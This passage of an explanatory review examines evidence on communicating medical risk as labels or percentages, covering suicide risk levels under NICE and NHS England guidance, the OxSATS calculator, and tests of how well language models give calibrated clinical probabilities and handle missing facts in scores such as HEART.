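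*The borderline effect for diabetes* tested how people react to imagined blood test results close to a cut point between two labels. The A1c test reflects average blood sugar over recent months, and doctors usually call a result of 5.7% or more "prediabetic". People whose results were labelled "normal" rated both their risk of diabetes and their worry roughly 0.7 points lower than people whose results were labelled "prediabetic", although the results were nearly identical. So a cut point can cause a jump in worry where the risk barely changes. The labels made no significant difference to people's sense of agency or their answers about medical care, so the experiment is weak evidence that labels change what people do.

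Some evaluative labels have no measurable effect. In *"R" you getting this?*, Vromans, Bol and colleagues (2024) showed 1,168 Dutch adults the reproduction number for COVID-19, which is the average number of people that one infected person infects. It was 1.38, so the epidemic was growing. Some participants also saw the number in the red zone of a coloured scale. The scale did not change how well people understood the number or how they felt about it. People with good numeracy became more willing to follow precautions such as handwashing after seeing the number, whether or not they saw the scale.

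All the participants had read a written explanation of the number, so the colours may have added little. The number also described the whole country, and a label on a personal test result might have more effect. But in Damman and colleagues' study of the Dutch disease calculator, the label on a personal result also made little impression, even though it determined who needed further screening.

### Anxiety and false reassurance

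One objection to risk labels is that "high risk" frightens people. In *The co-development of personalised 10-year breast cancer risk communications* (Gorman, Ruane and colleagues, 2022), 55 women who attended breast screening in the UK read draft letters about their risk and said what they were thinking as they read. The letters called a ten-year risk of 8% or more "high" and a risk from 5% to just under 8% "moderate".

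Some of the women thought that these names would make people anxious. Only one suggested a replacement for "high risk", and her alternative, "at-risk", is not obviously gentler. The women cared more that the letter explained what the category meant and what would happen next, and some wanted a phone number to call while they waited for an appointment. Even "average" frustrated some women, because it came without the reassurance of a below-average risk or any plan beyond a healthier lifestyle. Only five of the 55 women read a high-risk letter.

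Many of the women also wanted the letter to say how many people in their category would not get cancer. That would probably be more reassuring, but it could also affect decisions. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that a bad outcome seems less likely when people read the chance of avoiding it (a 90% chance of staying well) instead of the chance of having it (a 10% chance of disease).

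Most trials that measured anxiety found little effect on it. In the Cochrane review, four of the six trials that reported anxiety found no significant change, and anxiety was slightly lower overall among people who got a personal estimate. In the Scottish trial, average anxiety on a scale from 20 to 80 was 32.2 with numbers, 33.8 with labels and 36.8 with the standard positive letter. The shares who found the material distressing were 19.1%, 24.0% and 29.6% respectively, though these differences could be due to chance.

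More information did not seem to make people more anxious, which Digby and colleagues found encouraging. But the first two groups had also read letters that put them at much lower risk, whereas the third had read only bad news. Everyone answered the anxiety questions just once, after reading everything, so the scores can't show how someone would feel after a single "highest risk" letter.

Real results are more upsetting. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, a 2026 article on AI tools that label pregnancies, cites systematic evidence that a "high-risk" or false-positive result in prenatal screening raises anxiety in the short term, even when later tests rule the problem out. We can't tell from this evidence how much of the anxiety comes from the label rather than the news itself, since a pregnant woman who reads "1 in 50" may worry just as much as one who reads "high risk".

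There is a little evidence from real behaviour on whether anxiety also keeps people away from care. *Feasibility and Acceptability of Personalized Breast Cancer Screening (DECIDO Study)* describes an earlier study, PROCAS, in which women learned their ten-year risk of breast cancer. Those at high risk were more likely to return for their next mammogram than those at low risk, so learning their risk doesn't seem to have put them off screening.

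However, the comparison doesn't show that the high-risk women returned because they were told their risk. They were more likely to already think their risk was elevated, probably because more of them had relatives with breast cancer, and they might have returned anyway. Being told that their risk was low might also have made some of the other women feel safe enough to skip the next appointment. Gorman and colleagues list this kind of false reassurance among the main potential harms of giving women their risk. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run a trial in which they tell only some women their risk and follow both groups to the next appointment.

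### Two studies of nausea after surgery

*Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies of how well doctors use predicted probabilities, both at a hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands. The probabilities were for nausea and vomiting after surgery, which anaesthetists can help to prevent by giving drugs called antiemetics in advance. The first study used an assistive tool, which shows only the probability. The second used a directive tool, which also recommends an action.

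Both tools used the same prediction model, which estimates the chance of nausea and vomiting from the patient's age, sex, smoking, history of sickness, type of operation and type of anaesthetic, and whether they go home the same day. Its published formula gives a 77% chance for a 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets motion sickness, has abdominal surgery with an inhaled anaesthetic and stays in hospital. It gives a 7% chance for a 60-year-old male smoker with no history of sickness who has a different kind of operation with an intravenous anaesthetic and goes home that day. The model is only moderately accurate. Given one patient who will be sick and one who won't, it assigns the first a higher probability 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

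In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's probability on a screen throughout the operation or to work as usual. The anaesthetists treated more than 12,000 patients over two years. The researchers randomised doctors instead of patients because a doctor who saw probabilities for some patients might get better at judging the others, which would hide the tool's effect.

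In *Impact of Risk Assessments on Prophylactic Antiemetic Prescription* (2014), anaesthetists who saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery gave about twice as many preventive drugs as those who didn't, and matched the drugs more closely to that risk. But their patients felt sick or vomited just as often.

Kappen and colleagues could not establish why. The predictions may not have been accurate enough, the drugs may have worked less well than expected, or doctors may still have given too few drugs to the patients at highest risk. Anaesthetists in the comparison group were already giving higher-risk patients more drugs without using the tool.

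Interviews and a survey showed that the anaesthetists found the probabilities hard to use. They usually made this decision by intuition in a busy operating theatre, and working out from a percentage how many drugs to give took effort. Nausea was not always their main concern. They also had to weigh the percentage against factors the model left out, such as the risk that a particular drug would disturb a patient's heart rhythm or raise their blood sugar.

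*Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) reports the second study, in which the researchers added a treatment recommendation, based largely on international guidelines, to the probability. The study compared patients treated before the new tool arrived with patients treated afterwards. This time the doctors' prescribing improved substantially and fewer patients were sick.

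This result is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomise anyone. Anything else that changed at the hospital between the two periods could have reduced nausea. For example, 34 of the 42 senior anaesthetists had taken part in the first trial and since received its results, which may have prompted them to give more drugs. The researchers also never tested the two formats side by side, so the comparison between them relies on two studies from different years.

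Kappen and colleagues still think the recommendation probably caused the improvement. The change in prescribing was large, and the changes in both prescribing and sickness varied with patients' predicted risk. A general drift towards giving everyone more drugs would be less likely to produce that pattern. The explanation also fits what the anaesthetists had said about the effort of using a bare percentage. But the evidence comes from one hospital and covers one fairly minor outcome, and researchers have formally measured the effect on patients' health for only a very small share of medical prediction models.

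### Why a recommendation is different from a risk label

In the Utrecht studies, doctors did better with a directive tool, which gave the probability and added what to do about it, than with a percentage alone. The tool did not replace the probability with "high risk", so the studies are not evidence for risk labels.

A label would have left the anaesthetists with much the same problem. An anaesthetist who knows that a patient belongs to a group at "high risk" of being sick still has to decide whether to give one drug or three. Neither study tested a label, so they don't show whether one would have worked better or worse than the percentage.

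A label can come with a recommendation, as a low HEART score often does, and the anaesthetists suggested attaching one to each category of risk. If such a scheme improves care, the recommendation may account for most of the improvement. Testing this would require a trial that gives some doctors the label alone and others the label with the recommendation.

A recommendation may be wrong for a particular patient because its built-in decision threshold doesn't suit them or because the model lacks information that the doctor has. Kappen and colleagues warn that doctors who don't understand what went into a prediction may choose the wrong treatment, so that the tool does more harm than good. Clinicians in the Kenyan study often followed bad advice, and a format that makes doctors more likely to follow good advice could make them more likely to follow bad advice too.

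## Why did health authorities in England reject risk levels for suicide?

Health authorities in England concluded that low, medium and high risk labels predict suicide poorly, make a changeable risk seem fixed, and give services a reason to turn people away. They also rejected scoring tools, including those that give a percentage.

### What the guidance forbids and what replaces it

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, issued its current guideline on self-harm in September 2022. In it, NICE tells staff not to use questionnaires, scoring tools, or low, medium and high risk levels to predict suicide or further self-harm. Staff also should not use them to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. NICE's recommendations are not mandatory, and clinicians can depart from them when a patient's circumstances call for it.

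NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, published in April 2025, goes further and applies to all mental health practitioners in England, whether or not the patient has self-harmed. It calls "static risk stratification" (sorting people into fixed risk levels) "unacceptable" and tells organisations to remove the levels from their record systems. It says the practice continues partly because staff wrongly believe it protects them from legal liability. The Royal College of Psychiatrists (RCPsych, 2025) welcomed the move away from "tick-box" assessments.

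The guidance replaces the label with a safety formulation, in which staff and the patient work out together the patient's current difficulties, what increases the risk and what reduces it. For one invented patient, drinking alcohol increases the risk and a close relationship with his brother reduces it. Staff and the patient then write a safety plan, which lists warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Staff must also consider whether the patient needs immediate help.

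Clinicians still need a quick way to tell each other how worried they are. NHS England suggests a sentence such as "I'm very concerned about their safety today". This gives a time frame and makes clear that the concern is the speaker's own judgement. However, it is also a coarse category, and colleagues may disagree about what "very concerned" means, as they do about other words for risk.

### The evidence behind the ban

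NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) looked for studies that compared people who had received a risk level with people who had not, on outcomes including repeat self-harm, suicide and patients' satisfaction with their care. The search also covered tools that use artificial intelligence, but it found no studies that made this comparison.

The reviewers instead included two British studies that did not meet their criteria. One compared risk ratings by emergency department staff with ratings by mental health staff, and the other compared psychiatrists with mental health nurses. Neither found that one profession was better overall at identifying who would harm themselves again within a year, and neither reported suicides.

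The committee therefore relied mostly on its members' experience. They had seen services offer some treatments only to people rated "high" risk. They also worried that a fixed label would lead staff to miss new dangers. NICE's *Rationale and impact* acknowledges that risk levels might help clinicians communicate, but says the potential harms outweigh any such benefit. *New guidance for self-harm* (Mughal, Burton and colleagues, 2023), which several committee members co-wrote, adds that the categories give clinicians false reassurance and lead services to exclude people in the low and medium groups.

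No study in the review showed that risk levels help or harm patients. Withdrawing a practice with no evidence of benefit is reasonable, especially if staff use it to refuse care. The committee's decision not to call for more research is harder to defend. The committee said new evidence might aid decisions but was unlikely to affect practice.

The evidence for what replaced risk levels is somewhat better. According to NICE, a full assessment by mental health staff reduces repeat self-harm over the following year. But Mughal and colleagues say the guideline asks staff only to "consider" safety plans because there were few good randomised trials of them.

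### What the 80% figure shows

NHS England reports that 17 people die by suicide in the UK each day, five of whom are in contact with mental health services. Staff had rated four of those five as "low" or "no" risk at their last contact. NHS England's guidance calls this the "low-risk paradox" and says it shows that risk levels don't work.

Data from a national inquiry into patient suicides support the 80% figure. NCISH's *Annual report 2026* (2026) found that clinicians had rated the immediate risk of suicide as low or not present for 11,750 patients who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023, or 81% of those with a recorded rating. The share did not change over the period.

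However, a label that ranks people correctly can produce the same figure. Suppose mental health services label 90,000 patients "low risk" and 10,000 "high risk". Over the next year, 0.1% of the low-risk group (90 people) and 0.225% of the high-risk group (22.5 people on average) die by suicide. The risk is more than twice as high in the high-risk group, but 80% of the 112.5 deaths are in the low-risk group because it is nine times as large.

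The 80% figure shows that "low risk" doesn't mean safe. Whether the label also fails to separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones depends on the share of all patients who receive it, including those who don't die. The table shows what 80% would imply for different shares.

| Share of all patients labelled "low" | Risk in the "high" group compared with the "low" group |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6 times as high |
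| 80% | The same |
| 90% | 2.25 times as high |
| 95% | 4.75 times as high |

If staff label 70% of patients "low", the label is misleading, because the people they call "high risk" are safer than the rest. The label is quite informative if they give it to 95% of patients. The inquiry's 81% covers only patients who died, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth.

Effective care can also make a label look worse. Suppose 45 people in the high-risk group would have died without extra help, and the label prompts care that saves half of them. The low-risk group's share of deaths then rises from 67% to 80%, although the label has saved lives.

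Some of the ratings may also have been out of date. Clinicians were judging immediate risk, and about 17% of the patients who died had last seen a mental health service more than 13 weeks earlier, so a "low" rating for them could have been correct when it was made. But 46% had been in contact with a service within a week of their death, so old ratings probably explain only a small part of the 80%.

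The example also shows that a "high risk" group can have a low absolute risk when the outcome is rare. Of the 10,000 people with that label, more than 9,970 do not die by suicide during the year. The real suicide rate among mental health patients in England was lower than in the example, at 35.5 per 100,000 in 2023.

### The objection from Oxford

In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Oxford psychiatrists Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026) argue that NICE had too little evidence for such firm advice. NICE's review asked only whether tools improve patients' outcomes, so it left out a large body of research on how well they predict. But the two studies it included were about prediction, and the psychiatrists say it is unclear why NICE chose these over others.

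They also criticise NHS England for extending the advice from people who have self-harmed to all mental health patients without a new review. A 2016 guideline from Australia and New Zealand takes a similar position to NICE's, but a 2024 guideline for American military and veterans' health services supports screening with validated tools. However, the American guideline says that researchers have not yet established how prediction models affect suicide rates.

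Seyedsalehi and Fazel think well-tested models could help clinicians and direct scarce care to the people who need it most. But they say services should not adopt the models before researchers have tested their effect on decisions and patients. Fazel helped to develop several such models and declares this as a competing interest.

Their criticism of the review is convincing, since a lack of studies can't show that every tool predicts badly, but this doesn't mean services should use the tools now. Both sides accept that there is no good evidence that the tools benefit patients, and they disagree mainly about what to do in the meantime. A randomised trial in the United States is testing whether using a prediction model in mental health clinics reduces suicide attempts.

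### A tool that gives a percentage

One of Fazel's models, the Oxford Suicide Assessment Tool for Self-harm (OxSATS), is a free online calculator that estimates the chance that someone who has come to hospital after self-harm will die by suicide within six or twelve months. Fazel, Vazquez-Montes and colleagues built it from the records of 37,523 people in Sweden and tested it on another 15,649 from different parts of the country (*Risk of death by suicide following self-harm presentations to healthcare*, 2023). The calculator uses 11 facts, including age, sex, recent psychiatric illness and previous self-harm.

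In the Swedish test, the tool gave a higher risk to someone who died within a year than to someone who didn't about 77% of the time. When the researchers used a cut-off of 1%, only 18% of the people who died within a year were below it, compared with 80% in NHS England's figure.

Much of that difference could come from the choice of cut-off. The 1% cut-off put nearly half of the patients in the higher group, where only about 2% died by suicide within the year, compared with about 0.4% in the lower group. A service could reduce the low-risk paradox with almost any tool by labelling more people "high risk", but it would then have many more people to follow up.

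Fazel and colleagues argue that using probabilities reduces the paradox, which depends on dividing people into categories. This is true statistically, but a calculator that shows "0.4%" instead of "low risk" doesn't prevent any deaths in that group, and a busy clinician may find 0.4% just as reassuring.

A percentage also has to be accurate. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* (Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool in England for the first time, on 16,130 people who had come to an Oxford hospital after self-harm. The tool still ranked people fairly well (73%, against 77% in Sweden), but it predicted about 1.75 times as many suicides as occurred, partly because suicide was less common among the English patients. The hospital's records also lacked one of the 11 facts the tool uses, whether the person was taking psychiatric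 medication.

After the researchers adjusted the formula, the predicted total matched the actual one. A match is almost guaranteed when the same patients are used for both the adjustment and the check, so the new version still needs to be tested on other patients. The original cut-offs also no longer apply after the adjustment. A hospital that had adopted the Swedish version with a 1% cut-off would have put too many people above it.

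Clinicians' own judgement may be less accurate than a tool such as OxSATS. Lagerberg and colleagues cite the largest study to compare clinicians' judgement with a structured assessment, in which the clinicians did not predict suicide demonstrably better than chance. They scored 57%, where 50% is guessing, with a plausible range of 36% to 73%. The study involved a different group of patients from the OxSATS research, so it can't show that OxSATS would predict suicide better than an English psychiatrist.

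### What clinicians made of it

Ouaret Sorr and Ryland (2026), in *Clinician perspectives on the utility and acceptability of OxSATS*, interviewed 15 doctors and nurses who assess suicide risk in the health service. Each tried the OxSATS tool on two invented patients. Eleven of the 15 preferred a percentage to a category. They thought percentages better reflected that risk is a continuum, and some called the categories misleading and outdated.

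The clinicians did not agree on what percentage should prompt action. They wanted help interpreting the numbers, and responded well to an explanation of how many out of 100 similar patients the tool predicted would die. More than half thought the tool underestimated the risk for the invented patient with the higher score. Nine were concerned that it leaves out factors such as suicidal thoughts, recent life events and family support. Ten worried that tools like this could weaken clinical reasoning.

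The study measured clinicians' preferences, and nobody checked whether percentages improved their decisions. Eight of the 15 clinicians worked in Oxford, and both researchers belong to Fazel's university department. No patients took part. The interviews suggest that some clinicians would accept a percentage as long as it does not replace their own assessment.

### Which faults a percentage would cure

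Changing a risk estimate from a label to a percentage can't make it predict suicide better. A better model might help, whichever format it uses. A percentage does make weak prediction easier to see, because a clinician who reads "2% within a year" can see that most people with this score will not die by suicide, which isn't clear from "high risk". A percentage also keeps information that is lost when different patients are put in one category.

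A percentage also wouldn't help when risk changes within minutes. NHS England says that many people who act on suicidal impulses had no plan to do so even minutes earlier. OxSATS estimates risk over months, mostly from facts that change slowly or not at all, and some of the clinicians noted that its result might barely change between visits. A 1% risk over a year averages less than 0.003% a day, but the danger may be concentrated in a few hours. The yearly figure can be accurate for a large group without showing who is in danger tonight. Emergency staff, who have to decide whether someone can safely go home, found the long time frame less useful.

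A service can also use a percentage as easily as a label to refuse care. If it turned away everyone with an estimated risk below 1%, it would exclude the group in which 18% of the Swedish deaths occurred. Some of the others in that group would be in great distress and could benefit from treatment even though they were unlikely to die. A rule that a risk estimate must not decide who gets care would prevent this, and NICE's guideline already contains one.

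That rule leaves open how to choose between patients when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Hart, Lignou and Fazel point out in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment* that services already ration care through waiting lists and clinicians' judgement. They think a tool should be judged by whether it rations care more fairly than this. They give the example of older people, who are less likely to be referred to specialist services. In England, the suicide rate in the year after self-harm is about six times as high in men aged 55 and over as in men aged 15 to 24. A tool that takes age into account could correct for this neglect.

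But Hart and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool doesn't directly measure who would benefit from treatment, so services should not set priorities with it alone. Seyedsalehi and Fazel add that nobody has tested whether services refuse more people when they use a tool than when they rely on clinical judgement.

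## Can a language model produce a sound medical probability?

OxSATS calculates its percentages with a formula built on patients' records. A chatbot usually produces a figure such as "about 4%" without such a formula. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models can often identify which of two patients is at higher risk, but that their percentages can be far too high unless someone corrects them against real cases.

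The tests measure discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is how well the probabilities rank people by risk. Guessing scores 50%, and OxSATS scored 77% in Sweden on the same scale. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurred. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of death and 10% of them die, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

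### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked newer models how likely each patient in the ChatGPT Health study's scenarios was to need emergency care. They asked for a recommendation in a separate conversation, so that neither answer could influence the other.

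Developers can also use the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word and then picking one. Suppose the question is "Will this patient die in hospital? A. Yes. B. No." If the model's raw scores for the two letters are a and b, the probability of "A" is

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Scores of 1 for "A" and 3 for "B" would give a 12% risk of death. Chatbot users never see these figures, and developers can't always get them. For this reason, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini when they chose models in 2024 for *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025). Since then, several companies have released "decision models", which return a probability for each option on a fixed list and write no text.

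Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. If three out of ten answers predict death, the estimated risk is 30%. This is slow, and the estimates are coarse because ten answers allow only 11 possible values. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRIAGE* that it took about 30 answers per patient to do better than a single stated probability.

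Finally, a model can collect the facts and pass them to a validated calculator. The result is based on studies of earlier patients, and the main danger is that the model enters the wrong facts.

Researchers disagree about which of the first three methods is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that favour each of them and shows that the best method can change with the measure used, even when the model's answers stay the same.

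### Exam questions and real patients

Much of the research tests whether a model's confidence indicates which of its exam answers are right. Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from American medical licensing exams. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80 out of 100, whether or not they were right. GPT-4o, the most accurate, stated higher confidence for a right answer than for a wrong one about 70% of the time. Its next-word probabilities were higher for the right answer 87% of the time.

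Newer systems can be very well calibrated on exams but overconfident on written cases. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested a decision model called Jev on 172 questions from Spanish specialist exams. Jev got about 92% right, and its average probability was within two points of its accuracy. The study also tested it on written cases with 5 to 18 possible diagnoses. In the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was on the list, Jev gave its answers an average probability of 66%, but only half were correct. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, 98.5% were right on the exam and 85% (11 of 13) on the cases. GPT-6 Sol, which stated its probabilities in text, was more accurate on both tests, and none of the decision models had a practical advantage over it in calibration.

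A model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be well calibrated when it estimates a patient's risk. Somebody already knows the answer to an exam question, so a good model can justifiably be almost certain of it, but nobody knows whether a particular patient will have a heart attack next month. The chance also depends on how common heart attacks are among similar patients, which the description of one person doesn't reveal.

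### Good rankings on the wrong scale

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an open decision model of the same name that runs on a laptop. The researchers gave it records from the first 24 hours of each patient's hospital stay and used its next-word probabilities to predict death in hospital. It ranked patients very well, at 93%, but it greatly overestimated their risk. Its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died.

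The table compares this with other results for patients' outcomes or needs. The rows cover different patients, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method and model | What it predicted | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by GPT-5.1 (Jang and colleagues) | Death in hospital | 84% | 8.5 points |
| Stated by GPT-5.1 (Jang and colleagues) | Sepsis within six hours | 72% | 16 points |
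| Ten answers from gpt-oss-120b (Jang and colleagues) | Death in hospital | 76% | 24 points |
| Next-word probability from MedJev (Lee and colleagues) | Death in hospital | 93% | 29 points |
| The same, corrected with local cases (Lee and colleagues) | Death in hospital | 93% | 0.7 points |
| Stated by GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and others (Yamin and colleagues) | Need for emergency care | 95% to 99% | Poor for most models |

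GPT-5.1's 16-point error for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is especially large because only 4% of those patients developed it. Conventional prediction models trained on the same kind of records reached about 90% discrimination for sepsis. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found the same pattern outside medicine, where language models often ranked cases well but misjudged the absolute level of risk.

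The excellent rankings in the last row need some caution because the main analysis used the same 64 emergencies as the ChatGPT Health study's 52% figure, and these covered only two conditions. When the researchers added more conditions and counted the borderline cases as emergencies, discrimination fell to between 88% and 94%. The models were also predicting physicians' judgements about invented patients, which may be easier than predicting what happens to real ones.

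Older open models did much worse. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on three diagnoses, using the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients. On average, neither the probabilities the models stated nor their next-word probabilities ranked patients better than guessing. The next-word probabilities always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, so they barely distinguished between patients. Llama's stated probabilities of heart failure depended too heavily on one detail to be sound estimates. They were off by 77 points on average, but by only 1 point when the description also gave the patient's sex.

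*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on which type of care a patient needed and found calibration errors of 13 to 32 points. A baseline that gave every patient the same probabilities had an error of only 0.9 points, so good calibration alone does not show that a model can distinguish between patients who need different care.

### Correcting the scale

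A model that ranks patients well but gives the wrong percentages is fairly easy to correct, provided that someone knows what happened to similar patients. Lee and colleagues converted each probability to odds and adjusted the logarithm of the odds:

new log-odds = m × old log-odds + c.

They chose m and c to fit patients whose outcomes they knew. In the simplest version, m is 1 and the correction divides every patient's odds by the same amount. Dividing the odds by 17 turns a probability of 31.2% into 2.6%, and would turn 60% into about 8%. The patients stay in the same order, so discrimination does not change.

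In the study, a correction based on 50 local cases reduced the calibration error to about 3 points. Predicting a 0% risk of death for every patient would have had a smaller error of 2.6 points, which is the death rate. Fifty such patients include one or two deaths on average, which is very little to base a correction on. With more cases, the error fell to 0.7 points.

The correction also has to be fitted to the kind of case it will be used on. A correction fitted to exam questions increased the calibration error on a set of diagnostic cases from 7 to 11 points. A hospital can compare predictions with its own records, but a company whose chatbot answers questions from people at home often won't find out which users had a heart attack.

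Yamin and colleagues suggest a partial fix, which is to change the cut-off for action without changing the model's probabilities. If a hospital considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and the probabilities are sound, it should refer anyone whose probability of an emergency is above 1/6, or about 17%. If a model's probabilities are too high, the hospital could instead use whichever cut-off produces the best decisions on cases its doctors have reviewed, perhaps 40%. This can improve decisions, but any probability shown to a patient would still be too high.

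The same study suggests that some under-triage comes from how the model acts on its estimate, not from the estimate itself. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals.

### Why stated probabilities bunch together

Jang and colleagues asked two open models to estimate the chance that each of 3,228 intensive care patients would die in hospital. When it answered without reasoning first, gpt-oss-120b gave 37% of the patients the same estimate. Seven values made up 75% of its estimates, and seven made up 87% of those from the other model, Qwen3-14B. Bentegeac and colleagues found that models rating their confidence in exam answers also reused a few values, mostly multiples of 5.

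One likely reason language models give round percentages is that they write them as they write any other text, and people's writing is full of round numbers. Training also does little to make these percentages more exact. Medical records show whether a patient died but not the patient's true probability of dying, so the model has no correct percentage to learn from. But training can adjust a next-word probability directly, by raising the probability of "yes" for patients who died and lowering it for those who survived.

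Bunching matters because patients with the same number can't be ranked. The most common value from gpt-oss-120b covered about 1,200 people. If a hospital could watch only 100 of them closely, it couldn't use the model's number to choose which ones. A model that mostly uses seven values is in effect assigning one of seven labels, even though each looks like a measurement. Round numbers are also too coarse for small risks. A model that used only multiples of 5 would have to give a patient with a 4% risk either 0% or 5%, and could not express the 2% threshold for testing that Kline and colleagues calculated.

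Next-word probabilities are much finer-grained, and gpt-oss-120b produced 1,375 different values for the same patients. But having more values doesn't make the estimates more accurate, and reasoning before answering can make them useless. When gpt-oss-120b wrote out its reasoning first, it assigned a probability of at least 99.98% to its chosen outcome for every patient. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, which made the next word almost certain. The reasoning also tended to list evidence for only one outcome.

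Jang and colleagues trained a small model to write separate cases for survival and death, then took its next-word probability before it could state a verdict. Across five sets of hospital data, the model's calibration error averaged 3.8 points, and it ranked patients about as well as the best specialised prediction models. This is good evidence that training can produce sound probabilities for a specific task, but it doesn't show that a general chatbot produces them.

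### The HEART score

A validated calculator avoids many of these problems. In the HEART score for chest pain, the five items earn their 0 to 2 points as follows:

- History: how suspicious the patient's account of the pain is.
- Electrocardiogram: normal, mildly abnormal, or clearly abnormal.
- Age: older patients get more points.
- Risk factors: smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure and similar conditions.
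- Troponin: normal, up to three times the normal limit, or higher than that.

A total of 0 to 3 is low risk, 4 to 6 is moderate and 7 or more is high. Researchers can estimate a probability for each band from the outcomes of earlier patients, but the score alone does not give one. In the comparison of HEART and EDACS described earlier, 13 of the 118 moderate-risk patients (11%) had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with none of the low-risk patients and 56.5% of the high-risk patients.

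### When a missing fact counts as normal

Suppose a man scores one point each for history, age and risk factors, his electrocardiogram is normal, and nobody has recorded a troponin result. If software counts the missing result as normal, it will correctly add his points to get 3 and label him "low risk". But if his troponin is actually four times the normal limit, it adds 2 points, and the correct label is "moderate risk".

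Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, points out that MedCalc-Bench, the standard test of how well language models use medical calculators, assumes that missing facts are normal. To measure the errors this causes, he invented 1,200 emergency cases for six calculators, including HEART. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, leaving out some of the facts, and in half the cases the notes did not contain enough information to determine the patient's risk category. Counting missing facts as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. In a further test, this assumption gave the right category for 96% of patients when a tenth of the facts were missing, and for 82% when half were.

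The problem is worse for someone who asks a chatbot from home, without an electrocardiogram or troponin result. If the other three items of their HEART score add up to 3 points, the full score could be anywhere from 3 to 7, which includes low, moderate and high risk. Someone with 0 points on those items could still reach 4, which is moderate risk, and someone with the maximum of 6 could be at moderate or high risk. These three items alone never determine the risk band, so a chatbot that calls the score low must have assumed something about the missing tests.

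Models often fail to notice when they need more information. A test by You and colleagues included 37 points in patients' cases where the right response was to ask for more. The five models each recognised between 0 and 10 of these points, and recommended a type of care at the rest. When the researchers asked Jev directly whether it had enough information, it recognised 36 of the 37, but it also asked for more in 54 of the 98 cases where it already had enough.

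### Letting fixed rules decide

Vera Zúñiga's solution is for the language model to read the notes and for ordinary code to make the decision. The model marks each fact as present, absent or unknown, and supports each finding with an exact quotation. If the quotation isn't in the notes, the code changes the fact to unknown.

The code then works out the lowest and highest scores still possible. A patient with 2 HEART points and no troponin result could end up with 2 to 4 points, which could be low or moderate risk, so the code prompts for the result. A patient with 0 points and no troponin result could reach at most 2, which is still low risk, so the code can assign the risk band without the result.

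When Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes, this method chose the right category in 99.4% of cases and put 0.1% of patients in too low a category. It asked an average of 0.92 questions per case, about half as many as an equally accurate system that asked about every missing fact.

Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, did not need the fixed rules under ideal conditions. It asked the questions and ran the calculator itself, and got 99.6% right. The rules helped more when the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or didn't know. Accuracy then fell to 87.0% with the rules and 83.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 without them. Claude Opus 5.5 also answered in 2.7% of cases before the facts had settled the category, which the rules never allowed. Most of the lost accuracy came from cases where the system gave no category because it could not get a fact it needed, which is safer than guessing.

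These results are probably optimistic, since both the patients and the clinician were simulated and a related Claude model wrote the notes. Vera Zúñiga also tried the method on 584 published case reports. Only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART only 13% did. Emergency notes may be more complete than journal reports, but if a system always produces a score from such text, many of its scores must be guesses.

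### When a number would be false precision

A probability is falsely precise when it is stated more exactly than the evidence supports. "3.7%" would be falsely precise for someone at home whose HEART score could fall in any of the three bands. It would also be falsely precise, however many details the person gave, if nobody had compared the model's probabilities with outcomes in similar patients. Rounding it to "about 4%" would not help much if the true risk could be 1% or 15%.

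The strongest argument for a risk label is that a language model may be unable to distinguish a 3% risk from a 5% risk. If it can't, using "low risk" instead of a number loses no real information. A label can also be correct when the model's estimate is slightly wrong. If "low" means under 5%, a patient whose true risk is 3% gets the right label even if the model estimates 4%.

A risk label based on an inaccurate probability carries the same error. If a hospital used MedJev's uncorrected probabilities and called anything above 20% "high risk", a patient with the average prediction of 31.2% would get that label, although only 2.6% of the patients it assessed died. The label could also make the error harder to notice. A doctor might question a 31% chance of death in a patient who is recovering well, but accept "high risk" because it is vaguer.

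A label also can't make up for missing facts. For the man with no troponin result, "low risk" is no more justified than "2%", because both depend on the test being normal. His doctor can soundly tell him that his risk is low or moderate, and that the blood test will show which.

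## Do language models choose words that match the numbers?

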